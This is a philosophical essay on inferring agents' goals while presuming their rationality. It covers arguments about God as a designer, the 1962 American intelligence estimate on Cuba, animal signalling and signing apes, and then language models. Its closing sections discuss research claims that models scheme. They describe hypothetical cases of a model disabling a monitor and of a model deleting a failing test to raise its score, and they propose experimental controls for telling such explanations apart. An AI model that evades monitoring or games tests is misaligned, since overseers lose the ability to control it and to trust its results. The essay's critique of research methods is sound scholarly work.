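Creationists replied to Gould that he did not know what God would have wanted. In *What Is Wrong with Intelligent Design?*, the philosopher Elliott Sober (2007) accepts this reply but thinks it creates an equally serious problem for them. If nobody knows what a designer would have wanted, nobody can say what we should expect to see if there was one.

Few theories make predictions without additional assumptions. The laws of optics do not predict an eclipse until we add the positions of the sun, moon and earth. Similarly, "a designer made the eye" implies only that there are eyes until we add what the designer wanted and was able to do. Sober allows that we can add any goal we like. If we suppose that an omnipotent being wanted above all for everything to be purple, we can refute the hypothesis by observing that some things are not purple. But we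 can just as easily invent a goal that fits what we see.

He therefore requires evidence for the added assumptions that depends neither on the theory under test nor on the observation it is supposed to predict. If the evidence could depend on the observation, any theory could predict anything. Take the theory that rye bread prevents colds, and suppose there was an eclipse on Tuesday. Then either rye bread does not prevent colds or there was an eclipse on Tuesday. If we add that statement to the theory, we can deduce the eclipse. Someone who looks at a panda's thumb and concludes that God must have wanted a thumb like that makes the same mistake.

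Archaeologists can infer the purpose of a sharpened flint because they already know a good deal about human beings, including their need to cut meat. Sober thinks we have no comparable knowledge about a designer of eyes.

Dawes replies that rationality and optimality are independent constraints, because we get rationality from intentional explanation in general and optimality from the idea of God, and we don't infer either from pandas. This answers only part of Sober's objection, which was about both a designer's abilities and its goals. Dawes can specify the abilities, because he is testing the hypothesis of an omnipotent God. But his constraints describe how God would pursue a given goal, and give us little help in finding out what the goal was.

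Such explanations help even less when the designer is unknown. William Dembski, a leading defender of intelligent design, points out that the theory's designer need not be God, so the theory does not imply that living things are optimal. If critics cite wasteful suffering, Dembski answers as a theologian, trying to reconcile it with God's nature. Dawes replies that this works only for someone who already believes in God, since one cannot infer a perfect God from an imperfect world. Dawes is right that a reconciliation is not evidence. Dembski could say that he infers only a designer of some sort, but then he gives up the perfect knowledge and power from which Dawes derived the optimality condition, and he offers no other condition to replace it.

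### Whether God's mind is too unlike ours

We may be unable to predict God's actions because we don't know what he wants, or because we know what he wants but not what he could have done about it. Similarly, the stranger may have no idea whether Ana likes rye, or he may know that she does but not whether the near bakery was open.

Those who raise the first doubt say that God differs so much from any agent we know that we cannot guess his beliefs and desires. Dawes replies that we may assume God has a certain goal and see what follows, as scientists do with other hypotheses. He also says, in a passage quoted in a review published by Internet Infidels, that if our ability to judge what God would do is limited, "it does not follow that we have no ability at all".

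The first reply is sound, but we can use it only to test a goal that somebody has already proposed. The second is more useful if we can name something that God would or would not do. In *On Theism and Explanation*, Dawes told Marshall that he thinks we can predict that God would not create gratuitous suffering, meaning suffering that serves no purpose good enough to justify it. This prediction relies on an assumption about God's goals, namely that he is morally perfect, because a perfectly rational but cruel god might cause a great deal of suffering.

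Many theists deny that we can recognise gratuitous suffering when we see it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* describes their strategy as using the limits of human understanding to answer arguments from evil. If a fawn dies slowly in a forest fire, they say, God may have a reason that we cannot grasp. Dawes grants that they may have a point, but adds that they cannot then offer God as the best explanation of something else.

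A sceptical theist might answer that she is more confident about some of God's goals than about others. She may not know why he allows the fawn to suffer, but still be sure that he would want there to be life. However, God could have an unknown reason not to create life, just as he could have one to allow the fire. She has to explain why unknown reasons would matter so much more to her prediction about the fire than to her prediction about life. Peter van Inwagen defends a scepticism of this kind but does not face the problem, because he does not believe in God as an explanation of anything we observe.

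### Whether we know what God could have done

The second doubt, which philosophers call modal scepticism, is that we have no idea what options God had. When we explain why a friend chose chocolate ice cream, by contrast, we have some idea of the other flavours on sale. When we suppose that God could have made a panda with a better thumb, or fawns that feel no pain in fires, we may be imagining these creatures only vaguely, without knowing whether nature as a whole could contain them and still be otherwise as good.

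Dawes resists the most sweeping form of this doubt, arguing that we can see that one of God's options is better than another without knowing all of them. He also argues that theists who adopt this form of the doubt can no longer appeal to God's omnipotence, because omnipotence is usually defined as the power to do whatever is logically possible, and on their view we do not know what is logically possible.

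This last argument is a little too quick. A theist can believe that God can do whatever is possible without knowing what that includes, just as I can know that a shop will order any book in a catalogue I have never read. But that knowledge would not let me explain why the shop has a particular book in the window, and the theist likewise could not use omnipotence to explain why there are pandas.

Dawes concedes a more modest version of the doubt. He thinks we should have only limited confidence in our judgements about how God could achieve his goals, and Monton quotes him as concluding that "we can never be confident that any particular theistic hypothesis has explanatory force".

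He needs this conclusion because someone could easily meet the optimality condition through ignorance. A person who knows nothing about anatomy may be unable to conceive of a better thumb than the panda's, and so may the best anatomist alive, if the better design depends on something nobody has thought of yet. Our failure to conceive of a better way is some evidence that there isn't one, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely we would have been to think of a better way if it existed. We can estimate that likelihood for bakeries, but not for a being whose options include everything possible.

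The doubt also weakens arguments against theistic explanations, though often less than it weakens arguments for them. To reject such an explanation, we need to know of only one better option that God had. In the example of the flood, we know that a man can die without his neighbours drowning, because it happens every day. To accept the explanation, we would have to be confident that God had no better option.

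A reader of a blog post by the philosopher Alexander Pruss objected that we should reject a theistic explanation if we know the design is suboptimal, but it doesn't follow that we must know the design is optimal before we accept one. This is correct, but Dawes requires only that we cannot conceive of anything better. Our ignorance of God's options matters instead when he asks how confident we should be in the explanation.

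### What "best means" could mean without cost or time

The best way for Ana to buy rye is usually the one that takes the least time and effort. An omnipotent and eternal being has no need to save either, so it is not obvious what would make one means to his ends better than another.

When both bakeries sold rye, Ana went to the far one on only about 12% of Saturdays, because she preferred the shorter walk. Now suppose that she doesn't mind how far she walks. Both trips are then worth the same to her, and she goes to the far bakery half the time, however large β is, because β only scales the difference in value between the trips, which is zero. An observer who sees her pass the near bakery can no longer infer that she wanted something it did not sell. The adults who watched a circle go the long way round a wall could infer its goal only because they assumed that, other things being equal,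 it preferred a shorter path.

An agent can waste only what he could have used for something else. If God gives up nothing when he acts, then critics are wrong to call it wasteful for him to make pandas over millions of years instead of in an instant.

A means could still be worse because it fails, but an omnipotent God's means cannot fail. Whatever he wants to be the case is the case, as Dawes himself says in setting out the simplest form of a theistic explanation. If God wanted pandas to strip bamboo as fast as any animal could, they would. If they do not, then either he had no such goal or there is no such God, and neither conclusion tells us whether he chose his means well.

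It is even unclear why such a God would use means at all. If he wanted pandas to be well fed, he could keep them so without thumbs, bamboo or digestion. We can therefore nearly always think of a more direct way to reach the goal. If "better" means "more direct", the optimality condition rules out almost every explanation in which God uses one thing to bring about another. A theist can avoid this result by saying that God also values a world that runs by regular processes, but this adds to the goals she attributes to him, because he would then want the means partly for its own sake.

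The condition makes most sense if a means is worse when it damages something else that God cares about. Drowning four thousand people is a bad way to punish one man because a good God cares about the other four thousand. This is a good objection to an explanation that appeals to a good God, but it depends mostly on what we assume about his values and very little on the presumption that he is rational.

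There may also be no best option, either because value has no single scale or because God could always add a little more of it. Dawes answers that the best way to reach one goal need not belong to the best possible world, and that it may be enough to compare options. The first answer helps when the goal is narrow. But if every option has a better one above it, comparing options would force us to reject every theistic explanation, since we could always conceive of an improvement. Dawes also suggests that the idea of a perfectly good being may be at fault. Some theists prefer to say that God need only do something good enough. Kraay (2013), in *Can God Satisfice?*, finds this strategy behind several replies to arguments for atheism. If these theists are right, an imperfect thumb is no problem, but the presumption of rationality rules out even less.

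### Explanations that remain whatever happens

Dawes argues partly against Robert Pennock, who held that no observation could count against a theistic explanation. Dawes claims that every state of affairs rules out some theistic explanations, and that some states of affairs, such as gratuitous suffering, would rule out all of them.

Monton accepts the first half of this claim and rejects the second. Some people who believe in God do not think he is both omnipotent and morally perfect, and suffering is no evidence against a god who is indifferent to it. Even a perfect God might be unable to create free people who never do wrong, as Alvin Plantinga has argued, and God might have to allow pointless suffering for them to be free. Monton concludes that whatever happens will be compatible with some theistic explanations but not with all.

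He seems to be right, and his point holds even if we accept all of Dawes's claims about God's rationality. A God who wants whatever happens is perfectly rational, as Ana is if she wants to do whatever she does.

Monton does not think this ruins theistic explanations, because we can ask which of the remaining explanations are plausible. *Theistic intentional explanation* (Pruss 2013) tries to show how to judge this. Quantum mechanics gives some probability to cream in a cup of coffee gathering into a regular nonagon, but nobody rejects the theory for that, because it explains much better why cream spreads out. Explanations by God's will can likewise be better or worse. "God willed that there be life because life is valuable" is better than "God made platypuses to make us laugh". Life is more valuable than laughter, and there is no other way to get it, whereas God could make us laugh more by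 giving P. G. Wodehouse his sense of humour.

Pruss uses something like the optimality condition when he judges the platypus a second-rate way to make us laugh, but he thinks a second-rate explanation can still be true. He argues that platypuses do exist partly to make us laugh, because any value an outcome realises will normally give God a reason to bring it about, and God does not ignore reasons.

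This view has some appeal because an all-knowing God forgets nothing. Ana's parcel played no part in her walk because she had forgotten it, but perhaps every good reason for what God did played some part in his doing it. God would also have had reasons to do otherwise, though. A river without platypuses would be safer for freshwater shrimps, which is presumably some reason not to create platypuses. If there were no platypuses, we could cite the shrimps' safety to explain their absence. Pruss's view therefore always gives us a reason for what happened, but does not explain why God acted on that reason instead of the ones against it.

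The comparison with quantum mechanics has a similar weakness. Physicists can calculate how improbable the nonagon is from a theory they have tested. To say how improbable it is that God made platypuses as a joke, we would need evidence of how much he cares about jokes, which is the kind Sober asked for.

Pruss has a better answer to Sober when he compares God to a writer. We could explain any sentence in a book by some motive, but an explanation is better if the same motive shows elsewhere in the book. Nature seems to have a mathematical structure everywhere, so a God who wanted such structure would explain a great deal with one motive. This provides some of the independent support Sober wants, because we can infer the motive from the planets and test it on crystals. But each success also supports the view that nature has a mathematical structure nobody intended. To favour God, the motive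 would have to lead us to expect something we would not otherwise expect.

In the comments on his post, Pruss also denies that we need to judge whether something is optimal before we decide that God made it. If engineers became so good that every aircraft was perfect for its purpose, someone who knew nothing about engineering could see a helicopter, tell at once that it was designed, and infer that it was perfect. A reader replied that we have independent grounds for thinking that people design helicopters. Anyone with similar grounds for thinking that a perfect God made the panda can legitimately reason in the order Pruss describes. But she will then believe that the thumb is the best means to God's purpose because she believes that God made it. She still won't know what the purpose was, so she can't yet explain why pandas have that thumb and not another.

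Without independent evidence of God's goals, the presumption of rationality gives us only conditional conclusions. If God wanted to punish one man and cared about the rest of the valley, he did not send the flood to punish that man. We can reject such combinations of a goal and an action, as the stranger could with Ana, but we cannot tell which of the remaining goals God had, or whether he had any.

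Evidence of God's goals is at least conceivable. In a story of Monton's that Dawes retold to Marshall, astronomers pick up Morse code from a pulsar, a star that emits regular pulses of radiation. The sender claims to be an omnipotent and morally perfect creator, and correctly answers difficult questions that scientists have thought of but never spoken aloud. Dawes would accept God as a scientific explanation here if the same hypothesis also explained a range of other things. Suppose the sender also said he had wanted all bears to share one plan, and described an undiscovered bone that followed from it. If anatomists then found the bone, they would have some reason, independent of the panda's thumb, to attribute that purpose to him. They would still have to presume that he was telling the truth about himself, and Dawes mentions that a very intelligent alien civilisation might be playing a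 trick.

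## Rival governments, animals and AI systems

Observers can watch foreign governments, animals and computer programs for years and sometimes test them, so they know far more about them than about a designer of pandas. But their goals can still be hard to identify. When one of them does something surprising, the observer has to decide whether he was wrong about its goals, its beliefs or its rationality.

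### The American estimate on Cuba

In 1962, reports from Cuba began to show a steep rise in Soviet deliveries of military supplies. On 19 September the United States Intelligence Board approved an estimate of what the Soviets were doing there, which the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962) preserves in part. The analysts reasoned roughly as follows:

1. *The goal.* The Soviets valued Cuba mainly for its political advantages, and wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it.
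2. *The belief.* They "evidently" recognised that an offensive base might provoke the United States to intervene, which would defeat their purpose.
3. *The precedent.* They had never shown themselves willing to run so great a risk.
4. *The conclusion.* They were therefore unlikely to station long-range missiles in Cuba.

The analysts needed the presumption of rationality to infer their conclusion from the goal and the belief. They granted that medium-range missiles in Cuba would give the Soviets considerable military advantage, though they thought a submarine base more likely. The day before the board met, *Telegram 77871* summarised the judgement on missiles and added that it held unless there was "a radical change in Soviet policy not presently indicated".

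John McCone, the director of the CIA, was not convinced. While on his honeymoon in France, he worried about the anti-aircraft missiles that the Soviets had already sent. According to JFK: The Last Speech's *Cuban Missile Crisis September 1962*, he cabled his deputy on 16 September that they must study the prospect that the Soviets would secretly bring in ballistic missiles, which the Americans could not detect if Cuba's defences kept their aircraft away. The Soviets might therefore have sent the anti-aircraft missiles either to defend Castro or to stop anyone from photographing what they planned to build next.

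On 14 October an American spy plane photographed the missile sites.

### Kent's defence

Sherman Kent headed the board that drafted the estimate. In *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964), he admitted that its conclusion was wrong but defended the reasoning behind it.

Kent argued that the analysts had not ignored evidence. Observers in Cuba supplied more than a thousand pieces of information in the six months before the photographs. The CIA's inspector general later found eight that could be related to offensive missiles. Kent thought that at most three of these should have made anyone stop and think, and none of the three had arrived by 19 September. Aerial photographs had also repeatedly shown that observers on the ground were mistaken. Without direct evidence, the analysts relied on how cautiously the Soviets had behaved in earlier crises and on the assumption that the Soviets knew how angry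 Americans were about Cuba.

Kent then listed four assumptions that usually allow an analyst to predict a foreign leader:

- He is in his right mind.
- He cannot decide on a whim, because he has to discuss the decision at least with his advisers.
- He knows his country's traditional interests and the policies that serve them.
- He is well informed.

The analysts went wrong, Kent concluded, because they "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake".

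The "mistake" of Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, could have been to choose a bad means given his own beliefs and goals or, like Louis XIV, to choose sensibly on the basis of a false belief. Kent's own speculations point to the second. He suggested that the Soviets had perhaps seen the United States accept setbacks in Cuba, Berlin and Laos and concluded that its resolve was weakening. Perhaps the prize was so large that wishful thinking led them to underestimate the risk. He also wondered whether Moscow paid too little attention to its Washington ambassador's open reports because it preferred secrets obtained by its spies. All of these would explain why Khrushchev was badly informed, so they count against the fourth assumption on Kent's list but not the first.

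### What Khrushchev wanted and believed

Soviet records give some independent evidence about the goal. *Presidium Protocol 32* (1962) contains brief notes of a meeting of the Soviet leadership on 21 May about how to help Cuba "remain firm". Khrushchev proposed stationing nuclear missiles there secretly and announcing them afterwards. On 30 October, two days after agreeing to remove them, he told a Czechoslovak delegation that he had sent them to save the Cuban revolution. According to *Minutes of Conversation between the Delegations of the CPCz and the CPSU* (1962), he claimed victory because the Americans had promised not to attack Cuba.

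The October conversation is weak evidence by itself. Khrushchev had just retreated publicly and had good reason to name a goal he could claim to have reached. In the same conversation, he cheerfully admitted that his foreign minister had lied about the missiles. The May notes are better evidence, because he had no retreat to excuse yet. But they also record him calling the plan "an offensive policy", which fits badly with a purely protective aim. He probably wanted both to protect Cuba and to gain a military advantage over the United States. If so, the American analysts were largely right about the main goal. But, as Kent admitted, they never went on to argue that the Soviets might hope to deter an invasion more effectively with long-range missiles.

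The plan depended on keeping the missiles secret until they were ready to fire, and Khrushchev's belief that this was possible was poorly founded. According to HistoryNet, his deputy Anastas Mikoyan immediately objected that Cuba had few trees to hide the launchers, so the Americans would easily spot them and then bomb them. Radchenko and Zubok (2023) write in *Blundering on the brink*, republished by Bunk, that Khrushchev sent the commander of his missile forces to Cuba. The commander, an artilleryman who knew little about missiles, reported that palm trees would conceal them. An officer who later inspected the sites from the air saw at once that the trees could not.

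So Khrushchev seems to have been instrumentally rational and epistemically careless. Hiding the missiles until they could deter an attack was a sensible plan for someone who believed he could hide them, but he had been given good reasons to doubt that he could. The episode also weakens Kent's second assumption. Khrushchev did consult his colleagues, and one of them identified the flaw, but consultation makes a decision more rational only if the leader listens.

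### How certainty about beliefs makes an agent look irrational

Kent found the Soviet decision incredible even in hindsight. Invented figures can show how he might have reached that view. Suppose that successfully installing the missiles was worth 10 to Moscow, being caught and forced to back down was worth −20, and sending no missiles was worth 0. With these values, sending them was rational if the risk of failure seemed lower than one in three.

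The observer is 95% confident that the Soviet government chooses fairly rationally, with β at 0.5 in the formula from the bakery example, and gives a 5% chance that it might as well toss a coin. He thinks that Moscow put the risk at either 80%, as he would himself, or 20%. The table shows what follows from his confidence about this:

| Chance that Moscow put the risk at only 20% | Chance of missiles he should predict | Confidence that Moscow is rational, after the photographs |
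|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | 3% |
| 10% | 11% | 77% |
| 50% | 44% | 94% |

Allowing a small chance that the other side sees the world differently barely changes the observer's prediction, but it greatly changes his explanation. In the first row, he is certain that Moscow sees the risk as he does, so when the missiles appear, he can explain them only as irrational. In the second row, he still predicts that there will probably be no missiles, so the estimate could have been reasonable even though it turned out wrong. But when the missiles appear, he mostly revises his view of what Moscow believed.

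Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, similarly thinks that Kent and his colleagues pictured the Soviet leader as, in effect, a Western rational actor who spoke Russian and understood American public opinion. Kent's article gives no sign that anyone tested the assumption that Moscow knew how angry Americans were about Castro. Smith also doubts Kent's suggestion that the Soviets thought the United States was weakening. Citing the historian John Lewis Gaddis, he reports that Khrushchev considered the United States aggressive and was very worried about losing Cuba to an invasion. That would make the gamble easier to understand, since doing nothing would also have looked dangerous to him.

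Smith calls Kent's error both "mirror imaging", which is expecting other leaders to think as we do, and the fallacy of the "rational actor model". The first charge is better supported, because an analyst can presume that a leader chooses sensible means without presuming that he shares the analyst's beliefs about what will happen. The principle of humanity would have helped a little if Kent had imagined having Khrushchev's advisers and reports.

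Kent scorned the advice to see things through the enemy's eyes, which he thought as obvious as telling a pastry cook about flour. He described an intelligence service that set up an imitation Kremlin, staffed partly by former Communists. The staff soon produced impeccable Marxist solutions to Soviet problems, to which Stalin or Khrushchev "would not have given the time of day". Even with a general theory of how Communists reason, they still needed to know what the particular leader had been told.

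Kent also resisted having analysts report the worst an opponent might do, because he feared that policymakers would either stop listening or panic. But an 11% chance of nuclear missiles nearby seems worth mentioning, and an analyst can report that possibility without calling it likely. Smith reports that American policymakers have increasingly asked for worst-case scenarios since the 1990s.

### Vervet monkeys and Morgan's rule

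An analyst can at least assume that a foreign leader has beliefs and can be deceived, frightened or too hopeful, but even this is disputed for animals.

The intentional strategy helps predict what animals do. Dennett notes that we can design better traps by considering what a mammal knows and wants to avoid. The strategy even works on clams, if we say that a clam keeps its shell closed until it is convinced that the danger has passed. But Dennett also describes an electrician who worked out how to protect a water pump by reasoning that lightning wants the best way to the ground and is sometimes tricked into taking the second-best. If the strategy works for lightning, a successful prediction is weak evidence that an animal reasons.

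The psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed in 1894 that, in such cases, we should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental capacity if a lower one could account for it. His terrier Tony could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched Tony put his head through the railings in many places before he happened to lift the latch, and then slowly drop the useless movements. A visitor who had not seen this might have concluded that Tony understood latches.

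Morgan's rule works against charity, but evidence can override either. Morgan later added that his rule allows an explanation in terms of a higher capacity if we have independent evidence that the animal has that capacity. He was right to add this, because an account that uses only simple capacities may need a great many of them. Explaining each of a chimpanzee's tricks by a separate habit, for example, may require a longer account than saying that the chimpanzee knows where the food is.

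In 1983 Dennett proposed using the intentional stance to design experiments rather than to settle what an animal thinks. His main example was the vervet monkey, an African species that gives different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. In 1980 Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler had played recordings of these calls to wild vervets in Kenya when no predator was around. The leopard call sent monkeys on the ground up into the trees, the eagle call made them look up, and the snake call made them look down at the grass.

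Suppose a vervet sees a leopard and calls. Dennett distinguished several explanations, of which these are the simplest:

| Explanation of the call | What the caller wants | A test |
|---|---|---|
| The call is an expression of fear, like a scream | Nothing | He should call even when he is alone |
| He calls to make the others run | The others to climb the trees | He should stop once they are in the trees |
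| He calls to inform the others | The others to believe that there is a leopard | He should call more if they have not seen it |

Seyfarth told Dennett that male vervets travelling alone between groups climb silently into a tree when they see a leopard. This counts against the first explanation in its simplest form, though a defender could say that fear produces a call only when other vervets are present. Vervets sometimes go on calling long after the others have reached safety, which counts against the second. Cheney and Seyfarth later tested something like the third on macaques, another kind of monkey. They showed mothers a threat that their offspring either had or had not seen, and the mothers did not call more when the offspring had not seen it.

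These results support revising the goal we attribute to the monkey while still assuming that it pursues its goal efficiently. Calling when relatives are near helps them to escape, and natural selection can favour it for that reason. The monkey need not want to inform anybody or have any idea of what the others know. An observer who inferred from the call's benefit that the monkey wanted that benefit would be confusing the behaviour's function with the animal's goal.

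One of Dennett's anecdotes shows how easily this happens. During a fight between two groups, a vervet on the losing side gave a leopard call, though there was no leopard. Everybody ran for the trees and the fight ended. A later analysis of vervet calls found that males make similar barks in aggressive encounters, so he may have been barking at his opponents, even though the call looks like a lie. To show that he meant to deceive, we would need to see him give the call when it would help him and hold back when it would not.

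### What the signing apes wanted

In the 1960s and 1970s, several research groups tried to teach apes to communicate by signs. Their results show the risk of generous interpretation, because the researchers knew their animals well and had grown fond of them. When a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan, she signed "water" and "bird". Her trainers suggested that she had invented a compound noun, but she might have made two separate signs, one for the water and one for the bird.

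The psychologist Herbert Terrace set out to collect better evidence with a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Nim's teachers recorded more than 19,000 combinations of signs, and some of the patterns looked like grammar. Terrace and his colleagues then studied videos of the lessons and reported in 1979 that Nim often repeated signs his teacher had just made and seldom began an exchange himself. His longer combinations mostly repeated the same few signs and added no new information.

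The recordings gave no reason to doubt that Nim was acting sensibly. If he wanted an orange and his teachers gave him one when he made enough signs, signing was a good way to get it. Terrace gave up the claim that Nim was constructing sentences but still held that he wanted the orange. A written list of Nim's signs would not have been enough to make this distinction, because it left out what the teachers did.

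### Chess computers and coin detectors

For machines, the designers seem to provide what is missing for animals. Dennett's chess computer avoids taking a knight because it would eventually lose a rook by doing so. We can say that it wants to keep the rook, and we know why, since its programmers built it to win at chess.

Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, illustrate how far such an explanation depends on people. A drinks machine made in the United States contains a device that accepts quarters. If it accepts a worthless metal disc, it has made a mistake. If its owners move it to Panama, where a coin of the same weight and size, the quarter-balboa, is legal tender, the device works exactly as before. But accepting a quarter-balboa is now correct, and accepting an American quarter is a mistake. We can't tell which coin the device is supposed to detect from its behaviour alone,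 so we have to know what its owners use it for.

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, fit this pattern less well. Their developers train them on a large amount of text and then adjust them to produce high-scoring answers more often, rather than writing down a goal for them to pursue. The developers know what they rewarded, which is evidence of what the model will do. But several goals may have earned the same reward in training and lead to different actions elsewhere, as happened with the program that crashed round in circles instead of finishing the boat race. An account of a model's goals that has predicted its behaviour in every test so far may therefore fail in new circumstances.

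### Scheming and the lesson from Nim

Some researchers have reported that language models scheme, meaning they secretly and strategically pursue goals their developers did not intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared this research with the attempts to teach apes language. They argued that the ape researchers attributed human traits too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and had no clear theory of what they were looking for. They also argued that research on scheming risks repeating these errors.

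The comparison is most convincing where a test has no control condition. Suppose researchers instruct a model to reach a target at any cost, and it disables a program that monitors it. The model may have had a goal of its own, or it may have followed the instruction too literally. If it leaves the monitor alone when the researchers drop the phrase "at any cost", the second explanation becomes more likely. Without that second test, a transcript of the model's actions is rather like the list of Nim's signs.

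A developer could reply that anecdotes matter more here than they did with apes, because a model that has disabled a monitor even once is able to do so, whatever the psychological explanation. This justifies precautions, but it is weak evidence that the model was scheming. AI researchers also have an advantage over Terrace, who had only one chimpanzee, Nim, to study. They can run the same model a thousand times from the same starting point and change one sentence of its instructions.

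### Measuring whether a model is coherent

We can test whether a language model's choices are consistent enough for a goal to explain them. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues presented models with pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes and asked which they preferred. They then tried to give every outcome a number so that the preferred one in each pair had the higher number. This worked better for larger models, which also had fewer circular preferences, like Ana's among rye, sourdough and white. If a model chose at random within each pair, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a circle, but fewer than 1% did for the largest models.

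This is evidence that the larger models' answers have the structure that economists require of preferences, but weaker evidence that the models have goals that guide what they do. The models had to choose one outcome from each pair, even if they had no preference. A model that has learned from human writing which outcomes people usually consider better could also answer consistently without pursuing any of them.

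*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Alexander Hägele and colleagues, approaches the question through models' mistakes. They gave models the same task repeatedly and divided the error into bias, which is the same each time, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. They called the share of the error due to variance the model's incoherence. Suppose three programs each estimate many times how many loaves a bakery will sell, and the right answer is 100:

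| The program's answers | Average squared error | Part due to bias | Part due to variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 120 | 400 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 and 120 equally often | 200 | 100 | 100 | 0.5 |
| 80 and 120 equally often | 400 | 0 | 400 | 1 |

The first program might be trying to make the baker bake too much. It is much harder to find a goal that the third program's errors would serve. Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became. Larger models were more coherent in some experiments and less so in others.

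The two studies are compatible, because a model may rank outcomes consistently and still make erratic mistakes in a long task. Low incoherence also does not show that a model has an unwanted goal. The first program may merely have learned from a larger bakery's sales figures. As with Ana's detours, a regular error can come from either a preference or a defect, and the measure cannot distinguish between them.

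To decide between two explanations of an action, a researcher has to find circumstances in which they predict different behavior. Suppose a model is asked to repair a bakery's ordering software, and it deletes an automatic test that the software keeps failing. It may be aiming for a good score, or it may believe the test is out of date. The researcher could tell the model in one trial that the test is correct, and in another that nobody will count failed tests. If the model still deletes the test in the first trial but not in the second, the score is the better explanation. The model's written reasoning may also help, but it is a kind of testimony, and the researcher should check it against trials like these before relying on it.

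### What supports the presumption in each case

The grounds for presuming rationality differ between the three kinds of agent, and so do the mistakes to which they lead:

| Agent | Main ground for the presumption | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Its leaders have the same psychology as the observer | He assumes that they also share his beliefs |
| Animal | Natural selection favours behaviour that helps it survive and reproduce | He assumes that the animal wants whatever benefit its behaviour brings |
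| AI system | Training favoured actions that earned a reward, and researchers can repeat tests and examine the system itself | He assumes that it pursues what the developers meant to reward |

Shared psychology is the strongest of these grounds because it supports guesses about goals, beliefs and likely mistakes. An analyst who learns that Khrushchev had heard about the palm trees can understand the rest without a theory of Soviet leaders. Selection supports guesses about what an animal's behaviour achieves, but gives little evidence about what goes on in its mind.

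Language models learned from human writing, so they describe their aims and reasons as a person would, and an observer may too readily presume that their psychology is like his own. Their training gives some reason to expect human-sounding explanations whether or not those explanations are accurate. To rely on such an explanation, an observer needs evidence about what else was happening when the model produced it, like the evidence Terrace found in the video recordings.
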